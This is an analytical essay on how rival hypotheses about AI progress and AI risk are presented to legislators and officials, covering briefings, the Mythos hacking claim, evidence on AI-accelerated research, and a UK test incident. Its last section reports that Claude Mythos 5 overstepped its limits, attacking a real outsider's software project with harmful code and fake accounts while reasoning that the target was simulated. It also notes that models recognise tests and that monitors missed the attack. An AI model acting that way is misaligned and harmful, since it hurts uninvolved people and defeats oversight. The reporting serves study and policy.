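| Policy | If superintelligence is coming | If AI is a normal technology |
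|---|---|---|
| Transparency, audits, whistleblower protection | Helps | Helps |
| Technical expertise in government | Helps | Helps |
| Keeping AI from controlling critical systems | Helps, but may not be enough | Helps |
| Encouraging open models and competition | Could make AI harder to control | Helps |
| Licences to build powerful AI | Might help to contain it | Concentrates the market |

The failed forecasts barely weaken the case for the shared policies, because audits are useful whether AI makes discoveries in 2026 or 2036. But the forecasts would have misled an official who used them as a timetable and planned to have experts in place by 2029.

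A policy that passes the test under two views may fail it under a third. If Thompson is right that dangerous abilities will outpace society's defences, the shared support for spreading AI through the economy needs more conditions. The two sides can also agree on a policy but disagree about whether it is enough. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can control advanced AI without solving alignment, while AI 2027 expects controls other than alignment to fail once AI is far more capable than humans. An official who adopted only the shared list would have done most of what Narayanan and Kapoor want for safety, but only a small part of what the other side thinks necessary.

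The article states these remaining disputes clearly, in words that each side accepted as a fair account of its own view. This improves on their earlier exchanges, in which Narayanan and Kapoor complained that a reply by one of the AI 2027 authors had mostly talked past them. But the article gives few probabilities. All the signatories agreed that strong AGI would "probably" not arrive before 2029, though the AI 2027 authors agreed "only barely". Kokotajlo's median estimate was 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035. People who put the chance of strong AGI before 2029 at 1 per cent and at 40 per cent could both sign that sentence, and an official might want to prepare very differently for each.

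Other advisers have since used the same approach. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. In response, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) made 23 "low-regret" recommendations. According to Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, these include disclosure of how far each company has automated its own research and of any incidents in the process.

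### Indicators for telling the futures apart

At the end of their article, the signatories promised metrics that would help show which future was coming. They do not seem to have published a joint set by December 2026, but people from each side have worked on indicators separately.

Narayanan and Kapoor helped start CRUX, a project that gives AI agents long real-world tasks instead of benchmark questions. *Arvind Narayanan introduces CRUX, a platform to evaluate frontier AI capabilities* (Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance, 2026) lists the 17 researchers behind the founding paper, none of whom is an AI 2027 author. In the first test, an agent built a breathing-exercise app and published it in Apple's app store at a cost of about $1,000, making only two errors, according to a summary of *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*. The researchers told Apple about the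 result before publishing it, because it suggested that agents could soon flood the store with spam.

That is useful as an early warning, but it does little to show which side is right, since both expect agents to improve. The indicators in Toner and colleagues' report bear more directly on the dispute. Toner and colleagues describe AI research as a ladder that runs from engineering through running experiments and proposing ideas to setting strategy, and they knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs. Those abilities would have to improve for OpenBrain's multiplier to rise from 4 to 50. They also suggest watching whether human researchers at AI companies run out of useful work or keep finding new tasks that AI can't do. Another indicator is how much data an AI that is good at AI research needs to learn a different job. If it needs very little, the outside world may slow it down less than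 Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

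## What legislators were told about AI risk in 2025 and 2026

Most legislators learn about AI risk from a meeting, a hearing or the news, and few will read a joint article by rival experts. Between late 2024 and mid-May 2025, Leticia García Martínez of ControlAI, a campaign group, briefed more than 70 members of the UK Parliament and the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. One in three of them publicly joined the group's campaign, which calls AI an extinction risk and asks for regulation of the most advanced systems.

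### ControlAI's pitch

García Martínez reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that about 80 to 85 per cent of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks. One staffer thought ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes". An MP typically has three to five staff, many of them busy with constituents' problems, and some members of the House of Lords have none.

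Each briefing lasted about 45 minutes. García Martínez found that saying "AI poses an extinction risk" only made people ask how. He had more success showing them a 2023 statement by AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies that reducing this risk "should be a global priority", and then the list of signatories. Parliamentarians scanned the names, and some remarked that even Bill Gates had signed.

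The signatures are good evidence that the worry isn't confined to a fringe, but they don't show what share of experts are worried, because nobody lists the people who declined to sign. The statement also gives no probability, so the signatories may disagree widely about how large the risk is.

Some parliamentarians suspected that company heads were exaggerating to attract investors. García Martínez would reply that Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak about the risks, and that some employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to do the same. This is a sound use of diagnostic evidence, since people who lose money by giving a warning are probably not giving it for money. They could still be honestly mistaken, as most sceptics think they are.

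Other objections received less attention. One parliamentarian said that if a company's AI posed unacceptable risks, the board would stop it. García Martínez suggests asking such a person whether boards always work perfectly. That question shows that boards can fail but not how often, so it does not give the parliamentarian's rival hypothesis the proper test it deserved. García Martínez does not advise briefers to explain why some experts find extinction implausible, or what evidence would change ControlAI's own view. García Martínez also recommends citing the International AI Safety Report on loss of control, but does not mention that experts are divided about that risk.

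García Martínez wants one clear message because a parliamentarian who supports a campaign has to defend it to constituents and colleagues, and will avoid the subject if the arguments are too dense to remember. This is the reason for lines such as "AI is grown, not built", which means that developers train a system on data instead of writing its abilities line by line. Several parliamentarians and staff also said that technology firms often lobby them about AI's benefits, so ControlAI could fairly argue that it was presenting the side they had not heard.

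But a firm that describes better hospitals and a campaigner who describes extinction are not presenting rival hypotheses, because they are answering different questions and both could be right. A legislator who hears both still hasn't heard an informed person explain why extinction is unlikely. A 300-word summary of that case would take about two minutes to say aloud, so it would fit in a 45-minute meeting.

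The one-in-three figure measures persuasion and is a poor guide to understanding. García Martínez treats public support as the best signal because parliamentarians are too polite to call a meeting a waste of time. This measure makes sense for a campaigner, but it counts a member who understood everything and declined to give support as a failure. The figure also leaves out everyone who ignored the invitation. Some of the supporters may already have been sympathetic, like the legislators whom briefings won over in the field experiment on support for a bill. To measure understanding, ControlAI could borrow from the adversarial collaboration of 2023 and ask each parliamentarian, a month after the meeting, for the best argument on each side.

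### Three views in one booklet

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* is an eight-page briefing for American policymakers. It accompanies a longer report that the Federation planned to publish on 15 May 2026 with the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. The briefing describes three views of what kind of technology AI is and applies each to the problem of hackers using AI to work faster and with less expertise.

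| View of AI | What it implies about AI-assisted hacking |
|---|---|
| Mostly hype | The worry is overrated |
| Normal technology | Defences can spread over the next couple of decades and keep it manageable |
| Path to superintelligence | AI may soon carry out attacks beyond human control, so regulation has to change radically |

A legislator who reads the booklet learns that people can accept the same facts about hacking and still want very different laws. That is more than ControlAI offered its audience. But the booklet does not indicate how many experts hold each view or how likely each is to be right, and it gives hardly any evidence for or against them. A reader could easily conclude that the three views are equally well supported.

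The second row also needs more work because, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge, attackers don't have to wait for slow organisations to adopt AI. If attackers adopt it in months and defenders take decades, the problem may not be manageable even if AI is a normal technology. Anyone who expects slow economic change and fast-growing dangers, as Derek Thompson does, fits none of the rows.

The most useful part is a list of five questions to ask anyone proposing a policy. One is what evidence would change the person's mind about a risk, and the next is whether that evidence will arrive before it is too late to act. For extinction, it might not, since the adversarial collaboration of 2023 found no question that would settle much of the dispute by 2030.

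These questions would have helped the parliamentarians whom ControlAI briefed. One of ControlAI's main arguments is that AI companies should have to prove their systems safe before the public uses them, as companies must with bridges, drugs and aircraft. In its poll with YouGov, 87 per cent of the British public agreed. However, according to the Federation of American Scientists, existing tests often don't show how an AI system will perform in demanding real-world conditions, and there is no clear baseline for acceptable performance in high-risk settings. A law requiring proof of safety would therefore either block the most advanced systems or allow them on weak evidence. Supporters might welcome the first result, but legislators should know which one they are voting for.

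The booklet's recommendations are meant to be sound under all three views. Some clearly are, such as hiring technical staff and choosing early-warning indicators, each tied in advance to a decision. Access controls on powerful models are more doubtful, since they could concentrate the market if AI is a normal technology. The booklet does not check its recommendations against each view separately.

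### Senator Warner's sentence

The US Senate Banking Committee held a hearing on AI on 11 June 2026. The committee's official page, *AI and the American Dream* (2026), lists four witnesses, one from a technology trade association and three from research and policy institutes. The Democrats' account, *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks* (2026), focuses on chip sales to China and economic risks.

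During the hearing, Senator Mark Warner brought up Mythos, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected organisations because it was so good at finding security flaws. Warner said that within hours it had broken into "almost all of our classified systems", and named General Joshua Rudd, who leads the National Security Agency (NSA), as his source. No witness represented the NSA or Anthropic, so nobody on the panel was well placed to confirm or correct his claim.

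*The Economist* quoted the remark a few days later. *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Hacked the NSA's Most Sensitive Systems 'in Hours'* (Wright, 2026) describes what followed as a game of telephone, in which some readers took the quotation as proof of their worst fears. On 23 June an unnamed official gave the Associated Press a narrower account, which the radio station WGAU carried as *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). Other officials spoke to *The New York Times*, whose report Wright summarises.

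| Account | What Mythos did | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Warner, citing Rudd | Broke into almost all classified systems within hours | None in the sentence quoted |
| Official, to the Associated Press | Found certain flaws within hours, which doesn't mean it could exploit them in that time | A test that Anthropic ran with intelligence agencies |
| Officials, to *The New York Times* | Found flaws but did not exploit them | A controlled setting that outside hackers could hardly reproduce |

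A security flaw is a weakness that might let an intruder in, and exploiting it means using it to get in. Warner's version describes exploitation, while both later accounts describe only flaws. The later accounts also differ slightly from each other, since the first official left open whether Mythos could have exploited the flaws with more time.

The journalist who had quoted Warner in *The Economist* wrote on 21 June that the tests had surely involved other tools and very particular conditions, and that "it was a mistake not to have added caveats". Some outlets did better. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*, made clear that this was a red-team test and not an outside breach. ("Red team" has yet another meaning here, an authorised attack on one's own computers.)

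Other outlets changed more than the caveats. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, AP reports* (2026) has a careful headline, but the line below it presents Warner's words as a direct quotation from the NSA's chief. TechSpot's *Anthropic's Mythos AI reportedly cracked NSA classified systems in hours* added in its headline that this "would explain the ban", meaning a government order that month to keep foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* instead attributes the order to a threat report by Amazon that persuaded the administration, and adds that older models and Chinese open-source ones could already do what Amazon described.

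More than 100 security specialists made a similar point in a letter asking the government to lift the order. According to the Associated Press story in the Winnipeg Free Press (2026), they called the Mythos models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". If they are right, a legislator alarmed by Warner's claim would gain little from restricting one company, even though the specialists were not disputing that claim.

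It is still unclear who was right about the test. Warner named his source, while the officials who played the test down were anonymous and had a reason to reassure people. The NSA declined to comment, and Rudd's own words are not public. Most of the evidence would fit if Mythos found at least one flaw in nearly every system it examined and somebody described this as breaking in. Either way, the agencies would have to fix the flaws quickly, but only a real break-in from outside would be a reason to disconnect the systems at once.

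### The agencies' warning

On 22 June, while this story was spreading, the heads of six cyber security agencies from the Five Eyes published a joint appeal to business leaders. The Five Eyes is the intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) contains one forecast, that the most advanced AI models will exceed what industry anticipates and transform both attack and defence. The agencies add, "The timeline is not years, it is months."

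The agencies attached no level of confidence and offered no alternative view. Directive 203 calls for both, though a public appeal may not count as analysis. It is also unclear whether the agencies meant that models that surprise industry would be released within months or that hacking itself would be transformed by then, so nobody could grade the forecast afterwards. CyberScoop took it to mean that the public would have broad access to advanced hacking abilities within the year, which the agencies did not write.

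The missing alternatives did little harm to the business leaders the agencies were addressing. The agencies asked them to install security updates faster, replace unsupported systems, limit who has access and rehearse for a breach, and acknowledged that this advice was not new. The advice is worth following whether the change takes six months or six years, and even if AI is mostly hype, because ordinary hackers exploit the same weaknesses.

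The harm is greater when somebody uses the forecast for a different decision. Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, said the warning underscored what his committee had repeatedly heard from industry leaders, that China was "just months, if not now weeks" from matching American AI. He concluded that federal agencies needed support to use advanced American models. The agencies' text does not mention China, but it lent authority to a claim from an industry that would profit from the policy.

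### A failure of imagination

On 31 August the House Intelligence Committee published its *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* (2026), which examines how the government has changed since the attacks of 11 September 2001. The review quotes a witness, Benjamin Buchanan of Johns Hopkins University, who recalled that the original commission had blamed a "failure of imagination". He said that AI presented a similar kind of challenge. International Business Times' *Not Taking AI Seriously Could Lead To a Catastrophe* (2026) attributes the comparison to the committee itself. The distortion is small, because the committee endorsed Buchanan's call for urgency, and IANS (2026) reports that its chairman, Rick Crawford, also used the phrase "failure of imagination".

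The phrase assumes one explanation of the 2001 attacks. Bruce Hoffman, a terrorism scholar, had questioned that explanation in May 2026, when he told the committee that calling the attacks an intelligence failure deserved scrutiny. Hoffman's *Twenty-Five Years After 9/11* notes that the president's daily brief of August 2001 warned that bin Laden was determined to strike the United States, the thirty-sixth such warning. If nobody imagined the attack, the hypothesis was lost at stage 1, and agencies need more creative analysts. If officials had the warnings and did too little, the hypothesis was lost at stage 4, and more imagination would not have helped. Both may be partly true, since a warning that bin Laden would strike did not specify how.

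The committee repeats the original commission's advice to make imagination routine, including through red-team analysis, and warns against groupthink. It doesn't follow that advice in its section on emerging technologies, where it treats AI as a tool that enemies use for hacking, propaganda and gathering information, and does not raise misalignment. It also urges the intelligence agencies there to adopt advanced AI to stay ahead. Gizmodo's *The House Intelligence Committee's Latest 9/11 Report Has a Lot (and Nothing)* estimates that a tenth of the review concerns AI, mostly AI-assisted terrorism, and complains that the review contains few specific measures.

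This omission could change a decision about how fast to adopt AI. Suppose, using invented figures, that an agency adopting AI faster gains 10 if the AI behaves as intended and loses 100 if it is misaligned. Faster adoption is then worthwhile only if the chance of misalignment is below about 9 per cent. A legislator who has read only about misuse by enemies may see faster adoption as an obvious defence, and has no reason to ask how likely misalignment is.

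Two days later, *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on a survey of current and former officials about a closely related danger, humans losing control of AI. Nearly half of the respondents serve or have served in the Defense Department, so the worry extends beyond campaigners and AI researchers.

The headline figure is hard to use by itself. "Dozens" is a count without a total, and 40 officials would be 80 per cent of a group of 50 but only 5 per cent of a group of 800. "At least 10 per cent" also groups together people who should want different policies. In the earlier example of a government that can pay for safeguards now or wait a year, someone whose estimate is exactly 10 per cent never gains by acting now, but someone whose estimate is 40 per cent may well gain.

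### Which of them offered rival hypotheses

Only the Federation of American Scientists' booklet set out rival hypotheses for its readers.

| What legislators or the public received | Main message | Probability | Treatment of other views |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI's briefings | AI could cause human extinction | None | Objections to answer |
| Federation of American Scientists' booklet | Policy depends on what kind of technology AI is | None | Three views, applied to one example |
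| Warner's remark | Mythos broke into classified systems | None | None |
| Five Eyes warning | AI will transform hacking within months | None | None |
| House committee's section on technology | Enemies are using AI, so the agencies must keep up | None | None |
| Headline on the officials' survey | Dozens of officials take loss of control seriously | At least 10% | None |

The booklet gives no probabilities for its three rival views, and the only item that gives a probability does not present rival views. A legislator who wanted both would have had to combine the two sources herself, but the survey's question about losing control does not match any one of the booklet's views. Somebody who considers AI a normal technology might still think there is a 10 per cent chance that people will lose control of it, for example because companies and armies give it too much authority too soon.

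## Two AI disputes of 2026 written up for an official

Two disputes from autumn 2026 have enough public evidence for a short briefing to give rival explanations with rough probabilities. Experts disagree about whether AI has begun to speed up AI research and about why Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 attacked a stranger's software project during a British government test.

### Why AI models seem to be improving faster

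METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, had staff at Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks roughly twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

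The doubling is a rough estimate. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central figure of 1.9 times the earlier rate and a range of 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how one analyses the scores. Including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests.

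The other main evidence comes from OpenAI. A language model first learns to predict text, and its pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of this loss since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Cotra and Denain (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

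The difference matters because OpenAI associates certain levels of loss with new abilities. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics, and the company expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. Reducing the loss from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the old rate and less than six months at the new one.

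There are three obvious explanations for these figures:

1. **AI labour:** AI systems now do much of the work of AI research.
2. **Compute and money:** companies are spending more and training their models on more computing power.
3. **Misleading measures:** progress has sped up much less than the figures suggest.

More than one may be partly true, so the useful question is which accounts for most of the apparent acceleration.

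### Testing the three explanations

People often cite how much code AI writes as evidence for AI labour. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. Thomas Kwa argues in one of METR's *Notes* (July 2026) that, under standard economic assumptions, this increase implies coding agents have more than doubled each researcher's productivity.

But a company can produce far more code without making faster progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its research even though AI wrote most of its production code. The company's index of its models' capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

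Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior DeepMind executive, later seemed to contradict that report. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026) describes an interview in which he called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. AI may have begun to help more by then, or he may have meant different gains. The index deserves more weight than the interview, because an AI company's executives have a commercial reason to make its AI sound powerful.

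METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration at Anthropic. But DeepMind credited one model's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment.

The third explanation has more support in OpenAI's case. Kaplan (2026) of Anthropic points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on the later stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite almost three years of progress between them. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's sudden bend comes from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but adds that OpenAI admits it used little unseen text.

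Two indexes of general capability also show no break in trend at the point where OpenAI's loss shows one, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they benefit from writing longer outputs. METR also warns more broadly that the abilities most useful for AI research are becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

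Some researchers have tested directly whether AI can do the research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. In a July study by Kirgis and colleagues, agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the original researchers rejected both results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* cautions that the benchmarks on which agents do better cover only narrow tasks with easily checked answers. These results are only weak evidence against the hypothesis that AI labour speeds up research, because AI could do the engineering while people still supply the ideas.

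### The explanation missing from the list

The best rival to AI labour is a fourth explanation. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) points out that OpenAI's loss began to fall faster around the time of a model that Greg Brockman, the company's president, had described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI had also failed for two years to scale up pretraining. On this account, human researchers had accumulated improvements, which OpenAI applied together once it could train larger models. gw doesn't claim that this is definitely true, but faults METR for leaving it out.

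A similar argument applies to Anthropic. In late 2026 the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist noted in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Nobody credited AI agents for that acceleration, because agents were not good enough then. Anthropic's models showed no similar acceleration until late 2025, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reasoning models a year later. Epoch AI also dates an earlier acceleration to the arrival of reasoning models, although one of its four measures showed no acceleration.

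The timing at OpenAI fits delayed human research better than AI labour. *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, reports that OpenAI's agents completed 23 per cent of two-to-four-hour tasks without help in March 2026 and 46 per cent in October. The loss curve bent in February, before most of that improvement.

The matrix below includes all four explanations. As in the invoice example, each percentage is the chance of seeing the evidence if the explanation is true. The percentages are illustrative judgments.

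| Evidence | AI labour | Compute and money | Misleading measures | Delayed human research | Diagnostic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models improve twice as fast, and compute growth can't explain it | 60% | 10% | 20% | 50% | Yes, against compute |
| METR credits AI with most of the acceleration | 60% | 20% | 20% | 20% | Yes, for AI labour |
| OpenAI's loss breaks trend but two capability indexes don't | 20% | 30% | 40% | 40% | Somewhat |
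| DeepMind's index rises steadily | 20% | 30% | 30% | 30% | Weakly |
| Two models fail to match a human training method | 40% | 60% | 60% | 60% | Weakly |
| Kavukcuoglu credits AI's help | 60% | 40% | 40% | 40% | Weakly |

METR's verdict counts as evidence in the second row because METR saw data that others can't. The verdict is also more informative than Team B's was, because METR's staff had not expected much acceleration (Mowshowitz 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). The last two rows cancel each other out.

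If every explanation starts out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives these results, rounded to whole numbers:

| Calculation | AI labour | Compute and money | Misleading measures | Delayed human research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the original three explanations | 69% | 9% | 23% | – |
| All four | 44% | 5% | 15% | 36% |
| All four, without METR's verdict | 21% | 8% | 21% | 51% |

Leaving out delayed human research would have made AI labour look like a fairly safe conclusion. With all four explanations, AI labour still leads, but only because of METR's verdict. (The first two rows of the matrix come from the same METR assessment, so multiplying them may count some evidence twice and flatter AI labour a little.)

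Outsiders can't check that verdict properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Analysts outside the CIA had a similar problem in 2001 and 2002, when the agency sent most of its reports on Iraq's aluminium tubes only to senior policymakers. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic, which would at least let a second group of readers interpret the evidence.

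### A brief on faster progress

An official may have to act before then. Anthropic has set an early warning threshold for the risks of automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judges it plausible that the company's models had already crossed it in July, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

Suppose the official is considering an emergency limit on how companies use AI in their own research. The limit costs 10, and it prevents losses of 30 if AI labour is the main cause of the acceleration and none otherwise. It is then worth having if AI labour is more than 33 per cent likely. The estimate of 44 per cent passes that test and the estimate of 21 per cent fails it, so the official needs to see both. A brief could read as follows:

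> AI models seem to be improving faster. The leading explanation (44 per cent) is that AI now does much of the research. METR reached this view after 11 weeks inside Anthropic, but most of its key evidence is secret. Without METR's verdict, the figure is 21 per cent. The strongest rival explanation (36 to 51 per cent) is that years of human research are producing delayed results. The writer nostalgebraist argues that OpenAI had a similar speed-up in 2024, before AI agents could have caused it. A trial inside an AI company could show which explanation is right. Half of a set of similar research projects would use the newest AI, and half only last year's. If both halves progress equally fast, AI is not the main cause. We would then recommend dropping the proposed emergency limit on companies' use of AI in research, but keeping the reporting rules, which are useful either way.

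The brief gives numbers because the official American vocabulary would hide the dispute. Probabilities of 44, 36 and 21 per cent all count as "unlikely" under Directive 203.

The write-up names the holder of the rival explanation and gives a reason for it, because the 2002 white paper on Iraq did neither for the Department of Energy's view of the aluminium tubes. The reason matters more here because the holder uses a pseudonym, which carries less authority than a government department. The rival explanation also appears in the main text, unlike the two differing views on page 86 of the 2024 AI safety review.

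The write-up includes the trial because the experts in the 2023 adversarial collaboration often chose a less useful test, which was whether their own peers would change their minds. An official can ask a company to run a trial. Continued fast progress would be weaker evidence, because the higher rate could also last under nostalgebraist's explanation.

Philip Mudd of the CIA used to ask Red Cell writers what they wanted him to do, and the last paragraph answers that question. It does not tell the official to relax, because Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that anyone who doubts that AI labour caused the acceleration should conclude instead that AI progress comes more easily than people thought. That could also make an intelligence explosion more likely once AI does take over the research.

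This format is an illustration. The 2017 experiments on national security officials compared words with numbers for expressing individual risks, so they can't show whether officials make better decisions when they see a rival explanation next to the leading one.

### The attack during a British test

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In a July 2026 cyber security challenge, it asked several models to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* found that in 10 of 122 runs, an AI agent acted without permission against real people and organisations on the internet.

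Claude Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it tried to get harmful code into a software project whose maintainer was not involved in the test, and used fake accounts to press for the code's approval. AISI (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted.

Investigators have considered several explanations:

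- **Honest mistake:** the model believed that the maintainer was part of the simulation.
- **Biased reasoning:** it concluded that the maintainer was simulated because that let it carry on with the task.
- **Disregard for harm:** it made no difference to the model whether the maintainer was real.
- **Test conditions:** the way AISI had set up the test led to the attack.

The internet access in AISI's test was deliberate. An honest mistake was plausible at first because Anthropic had investigated earlier incidents in which somebody told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, when an error had in fact connected it to the real internet.

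AISI and Anthropic published their analyses on the same day in October. AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) supports the biased-reasoning hypothesis. Anthropic had found a similar bias in its own incidents. The two organisations shared transcripts and discussed their findings as they worked, so an official should not treat their agreement as two independent opinions. AISI is giving METR access for an independent review.

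### What the replay does and does not rule out

During long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has already done. AISI took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the harmful code and replaced misleading words such as "persona". It then added up to 16 pieces of information stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. In the replay, the model resumed the task on a simulated internet so that it could not harm anyone.

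Mythos 5 continued the attack in every replay, even with all 16 additions. When AISI questioned it separately, about four additions were enough for most of its answers to describe the attack as harmful and outside its task. When AISI then added an explicit instruction not to attack, the model still attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

| Finding | Honest mistake | Biased reasoning | Disregard for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
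| It attacked even when its notes said the target was real | Surprising | Expected | Expected |
| Asked separately, it usually said the attack would harm a real person | Surprising | Possible | Expected |
| Its clearly invalid arguments all favoured the view that the target was simulated | Surprising | Expected | Surprising |

The replay is strong evidence against the idea that telling the model the truth would have stopped it, but it does not show that such information never helps. Even if all 25 replays with the full set of additions ended in an attack, the information could still stop about one attack in nine, and the replays could have missed this by chance.

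The replay also can't show what the model believed in July. It started when the attack was already under way. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that recognising the harm early made attacks less common, but the models almost never stopped once they had begun. The additions were in the model's own notes, where it may have taken them less seriously than an order from a user. The replay was also a simulation, so a model that noticed this would have been right to disbelieve the notes. AISI thinks this did not undermine its main findings, because in a related set of tests Mythos 5 seldom said that its results were fake.

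A model with either biased reasoning or disregard for harm would have gone on attacking, so the first row of the table does not distinguish the two faults, but the third row does. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and every one supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 noticed that the project contained a file for an AI coding assistant and inferred that the maintainer was an AI. Human programmers use such assistants too, so the file does not show whether the maintainer was human. In some answers Mythos 5 even treated the date, 2026, as a sign of a simulation, although the model was released that June.

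Honest errors should sometimes have led the model away from attacking, and a model that simply didn't care about harm would not have needed excuses. But disregard for harm may explain part of the behaviour, since across the models AISI tested, only 11 to 57 per cent of attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

The fourth explanation, test conditions, also has some support. AISI had turned on internet access and turned off the usual safeguards. XenoSpectrum adds that some versions of the challenge had a configuration error, so the only intended solution required using a network that the instructions prohibited. AISI told The Record that its design choices had enabled the incident "to some degree".

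AISI built 100 varied, simulated cyber security challenges to find out whether the behaviour was specific to that test. Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs. When it did not, its stated reasons were mainly practical obstacles, while Claude Opus 5's were mainly the harm or the limits of the task. If such a result is twice as likely when the model's reasoning is the main cause as when the July test's conditions are, even odds between the two explanations become two to one in favour of the model's reasoning, or 67 to 33 per cent.

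### A brief on Mythos 5

> Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a government test. The leading explanation (67 per cent) is that it reasons its way past limits to finish a task. The AI Security Institute favours this because the model kept attacking after recording in its notes that the target was real. The strongest rival explanation (33 per cent) is that the test conditions were mainly to blame. The institute accepts that they contributed, since the internet was open, safeguards were off, and some challenges had no permitted solution. A further test could help decide between the two by giving the model long, ordinary office tasks that it can't distinguish from real work, with safeguards on and a permitted solution. If it stays within its limits, the rival explanation is probably right, and departments may let it work unsupervised with normal safeguards. Until then, they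 should keep it off the open internet and have people approve its actions.

The brief treats biased reasoning and disregard for harm as one explanation because a department would take the same precautions against both. Leaving out the loose instruction in the invoice example was harmless for the same reason. The brief omits the honest mistake because the replay made that explanation unlikely and neither organisation defends it.

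The brief is weak on who holds the rival hypothesis. AISI accepts that its test contributed to the attack, but has not claimed that the test was the main cause. RAND's readers had a similar difficulty with the intelligence paper that gave two teams' competing accounts. Before sending the brief, its writer should ask AISI's staff whether any of them holds the stronger view and, if so, include that person's reasons.

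The test has to resemble ordinary office work because AISI has studied this behaviour only in cyber security challenges. It also has to be indistinguishable from real work because of a dispute about why newer models behaved well. In the 100 challenges, Claude Mythos 5.1 tried to deliver harmful code in 0.3 per cent of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 never did. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed, while AISI can't rule out that the models behaved well because they recognised a test. The possibility of a test came up in only 2 per cent of Mythos 5's runs, and far more often in runs of the newer Anthropic models. METR's *Notes* describe a broader study of 55 tests, which found that recent models are increasingly able to tell tests of alignment from tests of ability.

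Automated monitors that read the model's reasoning may miss the problem, so the brief recommends that people approve the model's actions. Anthropic found that one of its monitors would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in an earlier incident, because the model's written reasoning made the attack look legitimate. An official who knew only that the department had a monitor might think the monitor was enough.
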